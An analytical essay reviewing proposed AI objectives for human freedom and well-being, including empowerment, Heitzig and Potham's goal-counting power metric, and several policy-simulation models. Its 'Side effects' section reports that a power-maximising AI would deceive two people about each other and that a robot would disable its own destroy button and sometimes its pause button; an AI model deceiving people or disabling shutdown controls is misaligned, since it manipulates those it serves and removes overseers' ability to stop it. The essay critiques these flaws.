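A policy model that maximises reported satisfaction responds to everything people want, including what they want their neighbours to do. One alternative is to measure what people could achieve, regardless of what they want. Researchers have developed two such measures, and either could serve as the objective of an AI system that assists people. Empowerment measures how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. A newer metric, by Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham, estimates how many different goals a person could reach.

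### Influence measured in bits

In *Empowerment* (2005), the computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a single aim that could guide any animal or robot. They noticed that sugar gives a bacterium time to reach more places, high rank gives a chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and money gives a person more options. Their general advice was to "keep your options open", other things being equal.

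Their definition treats an action as a message that an agent sends through the world to its own senses. If a is an action and s is what the agent senses afterwards, the number of bits that s reveals about a, on average, is

Σ p(a) × p(s | a) × log₂ [p(s | a) / p(s)].

The sum covers every pair of an action a and a sensation s. p(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, p(s | a) is the probability that it senses s after that action, and p(s) is the overall probability of s. Empowerment is the highest value of this sum over all choices of p(a).

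Suppose a resident's heater has four settings. If each produces a different temperature, the resident has 2 bits of empowerment over the room. If two settings produce the same temperature, empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and if the dial has no effect, it is 0. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that when chance plays no part, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results. In that case, empowerment ranks situations by their number of possible outcomes, much as Pattanaik and Xu's theorem ranks sets by their number of options.

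Klyubin and colleagues tried the measure on a simulated agent that moved around a grid and sensed the direction of a signal. Near the source, the agent could produce all 16 readings of its sensor within four moves, so the measure was 4 bits. Twenty cells away, it could produce only seven, or 2.81 bits.

Empowerment doesn't depend on whether the differences a person can make matter to anyone. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has four possible goals and three moves. One assistant blocks all four goals but lets the person flip any one of seven switches, or none, at each move. With eight choices at each of three moves, the person's empowerment is 9 bits. Another assistant freezes the switches and lets the person reach whichever goal they like. This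 allows only 13 possible histories (one of four goals at one of three times, or no goal at all), which is 3.70 bits. A system that maximised empowerment would therefore act like the first assistant, even though the switches are useless. Swapping the labels on a heater's buttons wouldn't reduce empowerment either, because the resident's actions would carry as much information as before.

### Counting goals instead

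The newer metric brings goals in. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, presented a first version, and Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, revised the theory. A goal is any condition of the world that a person might want, such as living near a sister. For each goal g, the AI system asks how likely the person would be to attain it if they were pursuing it. The answer, C(g), is 1 if the goal is already met. Otherwise it is γ times the expected value of C(g) one step later, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes slower goals count for less. A person's power, in bits, is

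I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum covers all possible goals and ζ (zeta) sets how heavily uncertainty counts against a goal. The table uses ζ = 2 and ignores delay.

| Situation | Calculation | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One certain outcome, no choice | log₂ 1 | 0 |
| A choice between two certain goals | log₂ (1² + 1²) | 1 |
| A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all | log₂ (4 × 0.5²) | 0 |
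| A choice of 12 dwellings, all certain | log₂ 12 | 3.58 |
| A choice of 12 dwellings, each with a 50% chance of refusal | log₂ (12 × 0.5²) | 1.58 |
| One of four outcomes at random, whatever the person does | log₂ (4 × 0.25²) | −2 |

In general, k certain goals give log₂ k bits, so the metric ranks certain options in the same order as the counting rule. It improves on a plain count when options are uncertain. A resident who can apply for any one of 12 dwellings, with a 50% chance of refusal, has as much power as someone who can choose among three dwellings and is certain to get the one they choose.

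Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for I from axioms. Relabeling goals must not change power, a better chance of any goal must increase it, and a goal that the person can't reach must add nothing. When two situations offer the same chance of some goal, that goal must not affect how they compare. Together, these conditions make power depend on a sum with one term per goal. Delaying every goal equally must not change any ranking, so each term is C(g) raised to an exponent ζ. Power must also rise when some of a person's chance of reaching an unlikely goal moves to a likelier one, which requires ζ to be above 1. Finally, power from independent parts of life must add up, so the formula uses a logarithm. Someone with 8 possible homes and 4 possible jobs has 32 combinations, which gives 3 + 2 = 5 bits.

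The axioms leave open several formulas for C(g), and Heitzig and Potham say they picked the simplest. The axioms also don't fix ζ. The main argument for ζ = 2 is symmetry: someone who can reach any of four goals with certainty has 2 bits of power, and someone who ends up in one of four outcomes at random has −2. But the revised theory also requires every possible state of the world to satisfy at least one goal, partly to keep power from falling below zero. This removes the negative values that the symmetry depends on.

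The coin tosses show that the choice of ζ matters. A patient who must choose between two treatments, each with two possible results at even odds, has a serious decision to make. With ζ = 2, this patient has no more power than one with no choice. Klyubin's measure gives them 1 bit, because the result shows which treatment they chose. It seems right that uncertainty should reduce a person's power, but hard to believe that having the choice should add nothing to it.

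### Eight brands of soap

Because the labels on goals make no difference, trivial goals count as much as important ones. Someone who can choose among eight brands of soap but has only one possible career has 3 bits of freedom, while someone with one brand of soap and two possible careers has 1 bit. If a person has both choices, doubling the brands of soap adds one bit, as does doubling the careers.

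Heitzig and Potham acknowledge in an appendix that the results may be distorted if some kinds of goal come in many more variations than others. As a remedy, they consider dropping the separate list of goals and treating every possible state of the world model as a goal. But then whoever builds the model decides which variations count. If the model records brands of soap but describes every job as "employed", having a choice of soaps still adds more to measured freedom than having a choice of jobs. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham had already rejected single states as goals, partly because the results would not hold up well when the model became more detailed.

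Another remedy, which they tried in one example, is to give goals different weights. The two careers beat the eight soaps if each soap goal counts for less than a quarter of a career goal. That gives a sensible answer, but only because someone has decided that careers matter more. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn that a robot maximising this metric can exploit the choice of goals.

### When a longer menu reduces power

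C(g) depends on how people actually behave, so the metric can allow for mistakes. Suppose a person chooses among k options, each achieving a different goal. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the chance of picking the intended option is e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where β measures how rational the person is. Power is greatest when k is about (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1). With β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is about 6.4, so having six options gives the person the most power.

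| Number of options | Chance of picking the intended one | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 |
| 12 | 40% | 0.95 |
| 50 | 13% | −0.22 |

An assistant that maximised this person's power would show them six of the city's 12 dwellings and hide the rest. With 41 or more options, the person would have less power than someone with no choice.

This fits Gerald Dworkin's doubt about whether more choice is always better, but a city can't decide what to do from a low score alone. A resident with few flats to choose from needs more of them, while one who chooses badly among many may only need a list sorted by rent. The formula also treats every option as equally confusing, but most people can ignore 40 flats they can't afford and still find the one they want.

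A more attractive consequence of allowing for mistakes is that an assistant has reason to confirm an order before obeying it. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and γ is 0.99. If the assistant obeys at once, C(g) is 0.89. If it asks for one confirmation, and starts again when the answers differ, C(g) rises to 0.96. A second confirmation lowers C(g) slightly, because the added delay outweighs the benefit of preventing more mistakes. An assistant that maximized only the person's present power would therefore ask for one confirmation and then obey.

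### Taking away someone's last choice

An assistant that increases one person's power may reduce another's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated this on small grids where an assistant could move boxes that blocked people's way. They trained it to maximise one user's empowerment, calculated from how that user was likely to act. Depending on the conditions, a bystander had less empowerment than with a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the grids. The training objective didn't reward obstructing the bystander, but it didn't take the bystander's empowerment into account either.

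Heitzig and Potham include everyone. They combine the power of all the people concerned into

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum covers every person and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the formula favours those with least power. Take two people with 1 bit each and ξ = 1. Their terms are 0.5 and 0.5, so the sum is 1 and P is 0. If the first person loses their only choice, their term rises to 1. The second person's term shrinks as they gain power but never reaches zero, so the sum stays above 1 and P stays below 0. No gain to the second person, however large, can make up for the first person's loss.

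The protection can fail when more than one other person gains. Three people with 1 bit each give a sum of 1.5. If one loses their last choice and the other two go from two options to five, the sum is 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, so P has risen. Heitzig and Potham prove that one person's last bit is safe against gains to k others, each starting with 1 bit, if k is no more than 2^ξ − 1. In a city with a thousand residents, ξ would have to be about 10. A floor of two options for everyone would give the same protection whatever the number of residents. Under either rule, the protected choice could be trivial, such as a choice between two brands of soap.

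### The case for not asking what people want

Most attempts to make AI systems useful start from what people want. Heitzig and Potham argue that this is fragile because people's goals change, different goals can explain the same behaviour, and predictions of what someone wants are always uncertain. An AI system that keeps many possible goals within people's reach doesn't have to guess which one a person holds. It needs only a model of how the world works and how people would act given each goal.

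Heitzig and Potham mention two rival approaches. In 2025, Ryan Lowe, Heitzig and colleagues argued for building AI around people's values instead of their preferences. In 2024, Alex John London and Hoda Heidari proposed that AI should support fundamental capabilities, in a sense close to Sen's. Heitzig and Potham object that both approaches need an AI system that deeply understands what things mean to people, and that the second also needs a list of fundamental capabilities, which is hard to compile.

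The argument is persuasive about individual wishes. A city can't keep track of what a thousand residents want this month, and a resident who wants a studio today may need a ground-floor flat next year. It is less persuasive against rival metrics. The soap example shows that counting reachable goals also requires a list of goals, and drawing up a good one means judging that a career matters more to people than a bar of soap. That judgement is at least explicit in a list of fundamental capabilities.

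Heitzig and Potham also suggest a compromise in which the AI system starts with no information about people's goals, learns about them from experience and gives likely goals more weight. A system that learned quickly would be more like an ordinary assistant, while one that learned slowly would keep more options open, including some that the person has never shown interest in.

### Side effects

Heitzig and Potham worked through a case in which the AI system would mislead two people about each other. Each person has one goal and can either cooperate or refuse. The chances of attaining their goals are:

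| | First person's chance | Second person's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Only the first cooperates | 1/3 | 1 |
| Only the second cooperates | 1 | 1/3 |
| Both refuse | 1/6 | 1/6 |

If each correctly predicts the other's choice, one refuses and the other gives in, since a chance of 1/3 is better than 1/6. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, P is then −3.32. If the AI system instead convinces each of them that the other will refuse, both cooperate and each has a 3/4 chance. This raises P to −1.83, so a system that maximised P would deceive them both.

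Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase people's total power. They also suggest penalizing false beliefs about other people's behaviour. The need for this penalty shows that the metric doesn't measure autonomy. Both people are more likely to get what they want, but they act for reasons that somebody else has made up.

In another toy case, the robot has a pause button and a button that destroys it. Being able to press either adds to a person's power, but destroying the robot ends its help for good. Heitzig and Potham find that in most versions the robot would disable the destroy button and leave the pause button working. If it expected people to pause it often, or if they depended on it heavily, it would disable both. The benevolent planner's subjects are in a similar position. On this metric, their power to dismiss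 the planner would be one more option, which a sufficiently helpful planner could take away. People may also end up with much less power than the robot, because a robot that does research for them could learn things that only it can use.

### How much has been tested

Most of these results are proofs or calculations about imaginary situations. Heitzig and Potham ran one simulation of their metric, on a small grid where a locked door separated a simulated person from their goal. The robot didn't know the goal and treated every open cell as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This shows that a robot can learn to help without any information about what the person wants. But the simulation couldn't test the rule for sharing power because it included only one person, and opening the door would have been the best action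 on almost any measure of freedom.

The revised paper has no new experiment and leaves practical tests to a companion paper. In November 2026 Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the two measures in 50,000 randomly generated situations, using ζ = 1. The rankings agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.58, even though every outcome was a possible goal and there were no useless switches to inflate empowerment. The choice of measure would therefore often change which situation an AI system prefers. The researchers don't claim that either measure is a safe objective by itself. None of these studies involved people, so nobody yet knows whether those with more power on this metric feel freer, or would agree that they are.

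### Where comfort comes in

The metric has no separate term for comfort. Being warm and being cold are both possible goals, and they count equally. A resident whose only option is an always-warm room has 0 bits, while one who can choose between two freezing rooms has 1 bit. Comfort counts only as a goal a person might pursue or as a help in reaching other goals. For example, a good night's sleep may lead to fewer mistakes, and treatment for a bad knee may let someone do more jobs. If a person can already reach 100 goals with certainty, relief from a pain that doesn't stop them doing anything adds one more goal, worth 0.014 bits. Access to another brand of soap would add the same amount.

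In an example from the 2025 paper, the robot can give a person a pill that would put them into a permanent coma. The person can reach the equivalent of 100 goals with certainty while awake, but only one in a coma, which is staying alive. If the robot's own discount factor, γ, is 0.99, it would hand over the pill only if the chance of the person taking it at each step were below about one in a million. The calculation has no variable for how the person feels, so it gives the same answer for a healthy person and for someone in unbearable pain if both can reach as many goals.

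Heitzig and Potham also mention a more modest use of their metric, as a limit on an AI system that is pursuing another goal. A city could look for the most comfortable policy among those that don't reduce people's long-term power. It would need a separate measure of comfort, and it might find no policy that meets the limit.

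## Policy models that score freedom and well-being

Nobody has yet built a policy model that maximises comfort within a limit that protects people's power. Existing models maximise other things. Two early examples are the AI Economist, which designs taxes, and Democratic AI, which designs rules for sharing money. A newer model of homelessness in Barcelona uses Sen's capability approach, and the Human Utility Factor is a formula for judging how far a country should automate its work.

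| Model | What simulated people do | What makes a policy good |
|---|---|---|
| AI Economist | Seek income after tax and avoid effort | Equality × productivity |
| Democratic AI | Imitate human players and voters | Votes |
| Barcelona model | Seek health and contact with others | More possible actions, better health, lower public costs |
| Human Utility Factor | Learn from the score itself | Agency × well-being × economic stability |

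Compulsion is a good hard case for all four. Suppose people keep the same income, care and free time but can no longer refuse what the policy gives them. A model that accounts for freedom should score this policy lower.

### Equality times productivity

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) simulates economies of four or ten agents who gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. Some agents are more skilled and earn more from each house. An agent's reward rises with its money and falls with its labour. A planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of every tax year, and the revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares. The agents and the planner use reinforcement learning. The agents first practise under random taxes so that they can respond sensibly to whatever rates the planner sets.

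The planner's main objective was equality times productivity. Equality is 1 if everyone has the same amount of money and 0 if one agent has it all. Productivity is total income. An economy with equality of 0.5 and total income of 1,000 coins therefore scores the same as one with equality of 0.8 and total income of 625 coins.

Zheng and colleagues compared the learned taxes with a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In a simple economy that meets the formula's assumptions, the planner learned taxes close to the formula's. In the building economy, its taxes outperformed the formula's by 12% with four agents and by 8.6% with ten. Saez's formula assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher tax on the best builder reduced that agent's demand for wood and stone, which lowered the incomes of the agents who gathered them. High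 earners also learned to shift income between years to pay less tax. *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier version of the work, reported a 16% gain over Saez's formula, with 47% more equality and 11% less productivity than an untaxed market.

The choice of objective affected which conventional tax looked better. Zheng and colleagues also tried a utilitarian objective, which averages the agents' rewards and gives more weight to those with low incomes. Saez's formula always beat a simplified version of American federal income tax on this objective, but often lost to it on equality times productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that such rankings also depend on which behaviours the model leaves out. The agents cannot emigrate, for example.

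Equality times productivity does not distinguish chosen work from forced work. Agents with little building skill learned to gather materials, and the most skilled learned to build. If the planner had ordered them into these jobs, their incomes and the score would have been the same. The objective also ignores comfort, because the effort of labour counts only in the agents' own rewards. A policy that worked everyone to exhaustion would raise the score if it increased income without increasing inequality. The utilitarian objective would at least count the extra labour against the policy.

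Zheng and colleagues warned that their results were not ready for use as real policy. Later work has changed the methods more than the goal. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) tests a new kind of planner in the same economy and still measures overall welfare as equality times productivity. *LLM Economist* (2025) has a language model set the taxes. In *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026), households choose how much to save and work, and the government can tax consumption, income and assets. The government's objective is production multiplied by an inverse measure of inequality, which is close to the 2020 formula.

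### A rule trained to win votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, tried to avoid choosing a welfare formula by training a system to design a rule that people would vote for. In each round of their four-player game, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10. The players decide how many coins to put into a common fund, the fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among them.

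Suppose the richest player puts in 5 of their 10 coins and the others each put in both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and three familiar rules would divide it as follows.

| Rule | Richest player receives | Each other player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins given | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins given | 2.5 | 5.0 |

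The last rule rewards players for giving a larger share of what they have, but it leaves the richest player with 7.5 coins, compared with 10 if they had given nothing. In the experiments, poorer players quickly learned to give more under this rule, but the richest did not.

Koster and colleagues recorded people playing, trained neural networks to imitate their play and votes, and then trained a rule to win the votes of these simulated players. They tested the rule on new people and used the results to improve the simulation. The learned rule mostly rewarded players for the fraction of their coins they gave, but returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. It won 66% of votes against equal shares, 61% against shares in proportion to coins given and 55% against shares in proportion to the fraction given. When the other players had only 2 coins each, it won 47% against the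 last of these rules, which was not reliably different from a tie.

Koster and colleagues' rule won more votes when it was trained on imitations of people than when it was trained on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. The rule trained on selfish players neglected the richest player, who stopped contributing, and everyone had less to share. It won only 43% of votes against the rule trained on imitations of people. That rule also won 63% of votes against human referees, whom the researchers had trained for about an hour and paid £2 per vote.

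These votes are better evidence of approval than a satisfaction survey, because players had tried both rules and knew their votes would affect their earnings. A rule with three of the four votes had a 75% chance of being used in the last rounds. But the players could not propose a rule, amend one or abolish the fund, so this was far from collective self-government.

People could use their votes to object to compulsion, but this would work only if enough of them shared the objection. Three players might vote for a rule that forced the fourth to hand over everything. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger of majority tyranny and suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective. They also say their results do not support "AI government" and that elected people should remain in charge of implementing policies.

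Much of the same team later used a different objective in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024). They trained a system to share out a common resource so that people would keep giving back to it. The system increased the players' total gains by being more generous when the resource was plentiful and temporarily giving less to people who failed to contribute. The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that they could explain, which performed about as well and was more popular. Since people preferred one of two rules with similar gains, total gains must leave out something they care about, perhaps being able to understand the rule.

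### Capabilities as possible actions

Neither of these models records what people are able to do. *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (Aguilera, Osman and Curto, 2025) proposes one that would, developed with charities and doctors who help homeless people in Barcelona. Only registered residents can see a primary care doctor there. Homeless people can register through social services, but many don't, and they often go without treatment until they need emergency care.

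The proposal translates the capability approach into a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe choices made one step at a time.

| Capability approach | Markov decision process |
|---|---|
| Resources and personal characteristics | States |
| Conversion factors | Transition probabilities (how likely an action is to lead from one state to another) |
| Capabilities | Possible actions |
| Missing capabilities | Impossible actions |
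| Values and needs | Rewards |
| Functionings | Actions taken |

The worked example compares two sick people. One is registered and can either get medical attention, which leads to better health and a reward of +10, or go without, which leads to worse health and a reward of −10. The other is unregistered and would value treatment just as highly, but can only go without and receive −10.

Now suppose that a registered patient decides to stay away from doctors. This patient also gets −10, so rewards alone cannot distinguish the two patients, but the registered patient has two possible actions and the other has only one. This is the same as Sen's contrast between fasting and starving, in a form that a computer can represent.

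The paper presents only a plan and a toy case in which treatment always works and bodily health is the only capability considered. Aguilera and colleagues had not yet decided how the simulated people should weigh urgent needs, such as relief from pain, against long-term values. They expected values to prevail, which may be unrealistic for someone who needs a bed that night.

A working simulation followed in *Agents Trusting Agents?* (Aguilera, Curto and colleagues, 2025), which placed 8 or 16 homeless agents and 15 social workers on a grid of 49 squares. Under the current policy, an unregistered agent must meet social workers twice before it can see a doctor. The proposed policy removes the registration requirement. Without care, an agent's health falls steadily, and when it reaches the minimum the agent goes to hospital. A doctor's visit costs 30 euros and a hospital admission 1,000.

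The simulation scores each capability by the actions open to an agent. Only access to a doctor counts towards bodily health. For affiliation, which means living with others and being treated with dignity, contact with social workers has a weight of 0.8 and access to a doctor 0.2. If a possible action counts as 1 and an impossible one as 0, an agent who can see a doctor but can't reach a social worker scores 1 for health and 0.2 for affiliation. Aguilera and colleagues report these scores alongside health, registration and public costs, without combining them into one number. The agents learn how to behave, but no planner searches for the best policy.

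Under the current policy, capability scores were lower, more agents ended up sick and unregistered, and public spending was higher because of hospital admissions. Doubling the number of homeless agents without adding social workers reduced each agent's chance of making contact with one.

The direction of the main result is not surprising. If treatment always improves health, and avoiding one admission saves the cost of 33 doctor visits, removing a barrier to treatment is almost bound to look good. The size of the effect would be more informative, but the simulation can't yet estimate it for Barcelona. The simulation has about as many social workers as homeless people, or more, while the city counted 1,063 people sleeping rough in 2022. Its data on individual behaviour are synthetic, made to match overall statistics. Tests with hundreds of agents and checks that the results don't depend on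 chance are still to come.

Trust is harder to model. In the simulation, agents with a history of trauma are among those less likely to approach social workers. The model treats this distrust as a motive, which affects the actions they choose but not the actions open to them. Someone too frightened by past abuse to ask for help would score as highly for capability as someone who is managing well without help. If the model treated trauma as a personal conversion factor instead, the frightened person's score would fall. As with the Italian women who stayed at home, the result depends on whether the researchers classify something as a preference or a restriction.

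The simulation scores only two capabilities, health and affiliation, so compulsory treatment would not lower either score. It includes refusing care as an action and links it to practical reason, the capability to plan one's own life, but does not score that capability. If police took every sick agent to a doctor, both scores could stay at 1. Adding a score for practical reason that counts whether agents can refuse care would fix this.

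### Language models choosing between households

Officials could also ask a language model for advice on homelessness without writing down an objective. *What Would an LLM Do?* (Le Coz, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of decision scenarios to test whether language models agree with experts, and with one another, about policies to reduce homelessness. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on a caseworker's task, deciding which households should get scarce intensive help.

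Pokharel and colleagues used questionnaires that 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people answered in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024. To protect this information, they ran two small models on their own computers. Each model compared about 40% of all possible pairs of households and judged which household in each pair was more in need. The researchers then used a statistical method to turn these judgments into a complete ranking.

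Each model ranked the same households twice, and the correlation between its two rankings was only 0.03 to 0.48, so a family's place in the queue would have depended heavily on which run the city used. Missing answers to the questionnaire also influenced some rankings. The rankings' correlations with official vulnerability scores ranged from −0.20 to 0.22. This is weaker evidence against the models, because critics say the official scores are biased and oversimplify people's needs.

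The researchers also tested how well each ranking predicted which households had received intensive help, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For single adults, the main official score reached 0.69 and the better language model 0.62. For families and young people, all the rankings, including the official ones, scored between 0.51 and 0.57. Luck may explain much of this, since the help a household gets depends on which places are free that week.

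Both models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and dated from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how consistent current models would be. Greater consistency would not settle what the models should aim for. In another test, Pokharel and colleagues gave larger models ten pairs of households with predictions of how likely each was to become homeless again. When given only these predictions, each model was highly consistent, but they followed different principles. GPT-3.5 chose the household at higher risk about 94% of the time, while the others favoured the one more likely to do well. A city that replaced one model with another could therefore reverse its policy on whom to help first without any official having decided to.

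None of these rankings depends on what the households want. The intensive option in the ten pairs was transitional housing, which combines a longer stay with supervision by a case manager. Some people might prefer a shelter bed and fewer rules, but the models had no information about these preferences.

### The Human Utility Factor

*The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) defines its objective as a score, the product of agency (A), well-being (W) and economic stability (E). Kandasamy, an independent researcher, proposes that governments use the formula to limit automation when it threatens jobs and incomes.

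The formula divides a worker's 55 flexible hours a week into 40 for work, 7 for family and 8 for rest. Automation saves h hours of work, of which a share α goes to family and a share β to rest. With Kandasamy's values for the United States, the components are:

- A = [1 − (1 − α − β) × h/55] × 0.95 × I
- W = √[(7 + αh)/7] × √[(8 + βh)/8]
- E = [(1 − G)/(1 − 0.41)] × (1 + 0.066h/40) × 0.95

The figure 0.95 is the share of people with access to work. G is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. It starts at 0.41 and rises by 0.02 × δ × (h/40) × (1 − α − β), where δ reflects how much of workers' share of income shifts to the owners of capital. I is 1 if wages are at least 85% of their original level and falls in proportion to wages below that. Wages, as a fraction of their original level, are (1 − δh/40) × (1 + 0.066h/40).

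Kandasamy tested the formula with simulated agents representing government, industry and the population. Some followed rules derived from the formula, and their choices came within 0.2 hours of its predicted best level of automation. This is weak support for the formula, because industry's rules were to move towards that level. Other agents learned by trial and error, with the score as their reward. In the American case, they ended up an average of about 23 hours a week from the prediction. They raised well-being from 1.0 to between 2.0 and 2.4, while agency fell from about 0.95 to between 0.65 and 0.75. The total score rose to between 1.4 and 1.7.

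The formula can reproduce this pattern. The table assumes that a quarter of the saved hours goes to family and a quarter to rest (α = β = 0.25), and that capital takes little from workers (δ = 0.1).

| Automated hours | Agency | Well-being | Economic stability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 35 | 0.65 | 2.17 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 2.34 | 1.01 | 1.43 |

At 35 hours, agency has fallen by almost a third and the score has risen by more than half. Kandasamy says multiplying the components prevents one from compensating for another, but this is true only when one of them is zero. Well-being has no fixed maximum, so it can make up for a large loss of agency. The result also depends heavily on δ. With Kandasamy's starting value of δ = 0.6, wages would fall by half and the score at 35 hours would be 0.83, lower than with no automation.

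In the last row, all 40 hours are automated and nobody works, yet the formula still counts 95% of people as having access to work and puts their wages at 96% of the original level. This row also has the highest score in the table.

Kandasamy usefully reports what the learning agents did and warns that a government could satisfy the score while defeating its purpose. But the paper is partly wrong to explain agency below 1 as a sign that wages have fallen below the living wage. Agency is already 0.95 before any automation, because 5% of people lack access to work. At 35 hours in the table, wages are still 97% of their original level, well above the floor of 85%, so agency falls there entirely because of how the formula counts time.

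The worker in that row has 5 hours of work, 15.75 of family time and 16.75 of rest. The remaining 17.5 hours count as lost. A person who spent them playing in a band or organising tenants would get no credit, although many people would call that agency. Someone legally forced to work all 40 hours would lose nothing. This component therefore has poor construct validity as a measure of freedom, and it fails the test of compulsion. The well-being score is also much narrower than comfort, since a worker with chronic pain and a freezing flat could score 2.17.

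The meaning of α and β also changes during the paper. In the formula, they are shares of time for family and rest. In the simulation, they are shares for retraining and transitional work, and in the conclusion, their sum is retraining plus income support. A government that spent more on retraining would therefore get a higher well-being score even if parents had no more time with their children.

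To prevent the outcome the learning agents found, Kandasamy recommends enforcing a minimum for α + β separately from the score. The formula for this minimum is unreliable because it leaves out well-being. Kandasamy excludes it because well-being equals 1 when nothing is automated, but whether the first automated hour helps depends on how fast well-being changes, not on its starting level. With α and β at 0.25, that hour raises well-being by about 3.3% and lowers agency by 0.9%, so the omitted term is the largest.

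A direct floor on agency would avoid this error. If agency could not fall below 0.85, automation in the recalculated case would stop at about 11.6 hours, with a score of 1.14. But the floor would protect agency only as the formula defines it. An employer could meet it by dictating how workers spent the hours they saved, as long as enough of those hours went to family and rest.

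## How measuring a value can narrow it, and who chooses the measures

The measure of agency in the Human Utility Factor does not count organising tenants, so it leaves out part of what people mean by freedom. Measurement can narrow a value in other ways too. People or machines can raise a number without improving what it stands for, people can come to want the number itself, and a definition can settle a moral dispute without anyone noticing. Fixing one of these problems often does not fix the others.

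### Leaving part of the value out

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) defines human development largely in terms of freedom, and UNDP (2025) calls people's choices, "within ever expanding freedoms", essential to it. But UNDP's best-known measure, the Human Development Index, covers only health, education and income, so the United Arab Emirates could rank in the top 20 in 2025 even though its rulers do not face elections.

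UNDP tried to fill this gap in its 1991 report, which ranked 88 countries on a Human Freedom Index taken from an existing guide to human rights. Many governments objected, and UNDP soon dropped the idea. The HDI therefore leaves out freedom partly for political reasons, which better statistics alone would not have overcome.

Indicators of agency, people's power to pursue their own aims, can be narrow too. Down To Earth's *Global human development progress hits 35-year low* (2026) lists two setbacks in women's agency from the UNDP report published on 1 December. The income gap between men and women has widened worldwide, and women's share of seats in parliament has fallen in 61 countries. Both matter, but a woman whose husband controls her wages gains little agency from a pay rise, and the number of women in parliament doesn't show whether women need permission to go out. According to NDTV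 Profit's *Human Development Stalls At Historic Low As Poorest Nations Fall Further Behind* (2026), the same report introduced an index of whether nature is accessible, respected and protected. If UNDP can build an index for something that broad, it shouldn't leave freedom out for being too broad.

### Raising the number without the value

Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. This became known as Goodhart's law, usually simplified to mean that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Campbell's law, which the psychologist Donald Campbell stated in 1976, adds that relying heavily on an indicator distorts the activity it was meant to monitor.

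England's National Health Service provides an example of both. In the early 2000s the government set a target that patients should be able to see a family doctor within 48 hours. Some practices met it by refusing to book appointments more than 48 hours ahead. A patient who needed to come back in a week had to phone again nearer the time and hope for a free slot. These practices recorded short waits, but their patients had lost the freedom to choose a later date, which the target did not measure. Tony Blair, then prime minister, learned of this from a member of a television audience in 2005.

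A target can mislead even if nobody games it. Suppose the city compares many housing policies by a comfort score that contains random error, and picks the policy with the highest score. That policy is probably good, but it probably also had a lucky error. If true comfort and the error are independent and normally distributed, the policy's expected true lead over the average is

measured lead × V / (V + E),

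where V is the variance of true comfort across policies and E is the variance of the error. If V and E are equal, a policy that scores 8 points above average is on average only 4 points better. A learning system that tries millions of policies will find bigger leads, but half of each will still be error. Better data would reduce E, but they would not have helped with the doctors' appointments, because the recorded waits could be perfectly accurate.

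### Wanting the number itself

The doctors who refused advance bookings may still have cared about their patients, but in value capture the number replaces the value. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) gives three conditions for this. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still developing. They enter a setting that offers an explicit, usually simplified, version of those values. That version then comes to dominate their reasoning without being adapted to their circumstances. Nguyen's opening example is a couple on holiday in Europe who would not go to the opera with a friend because it involved too few steps for their fitness trackers.

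People can use a number without undergoing value capture. Someone who counts steps to get healthier, and checks every few months whether they feel better, still judges the count by their own goal. Nguyen also describes a less obvious form of value capture, in which people still describe their values in the same words but judge each particular case by the metric. A housing official might sincerely believe in residents' freedom but base every decision only on the number of dwellings on the list.

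Nguyen takes a public policy example from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry's account of the HDI. UNDP published the ranking with a long report and clear warnings that it was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became very eager to improve their rank, although doing so brought no concrete reward. Nguyen concludes that the index had captured the values of entire governments.

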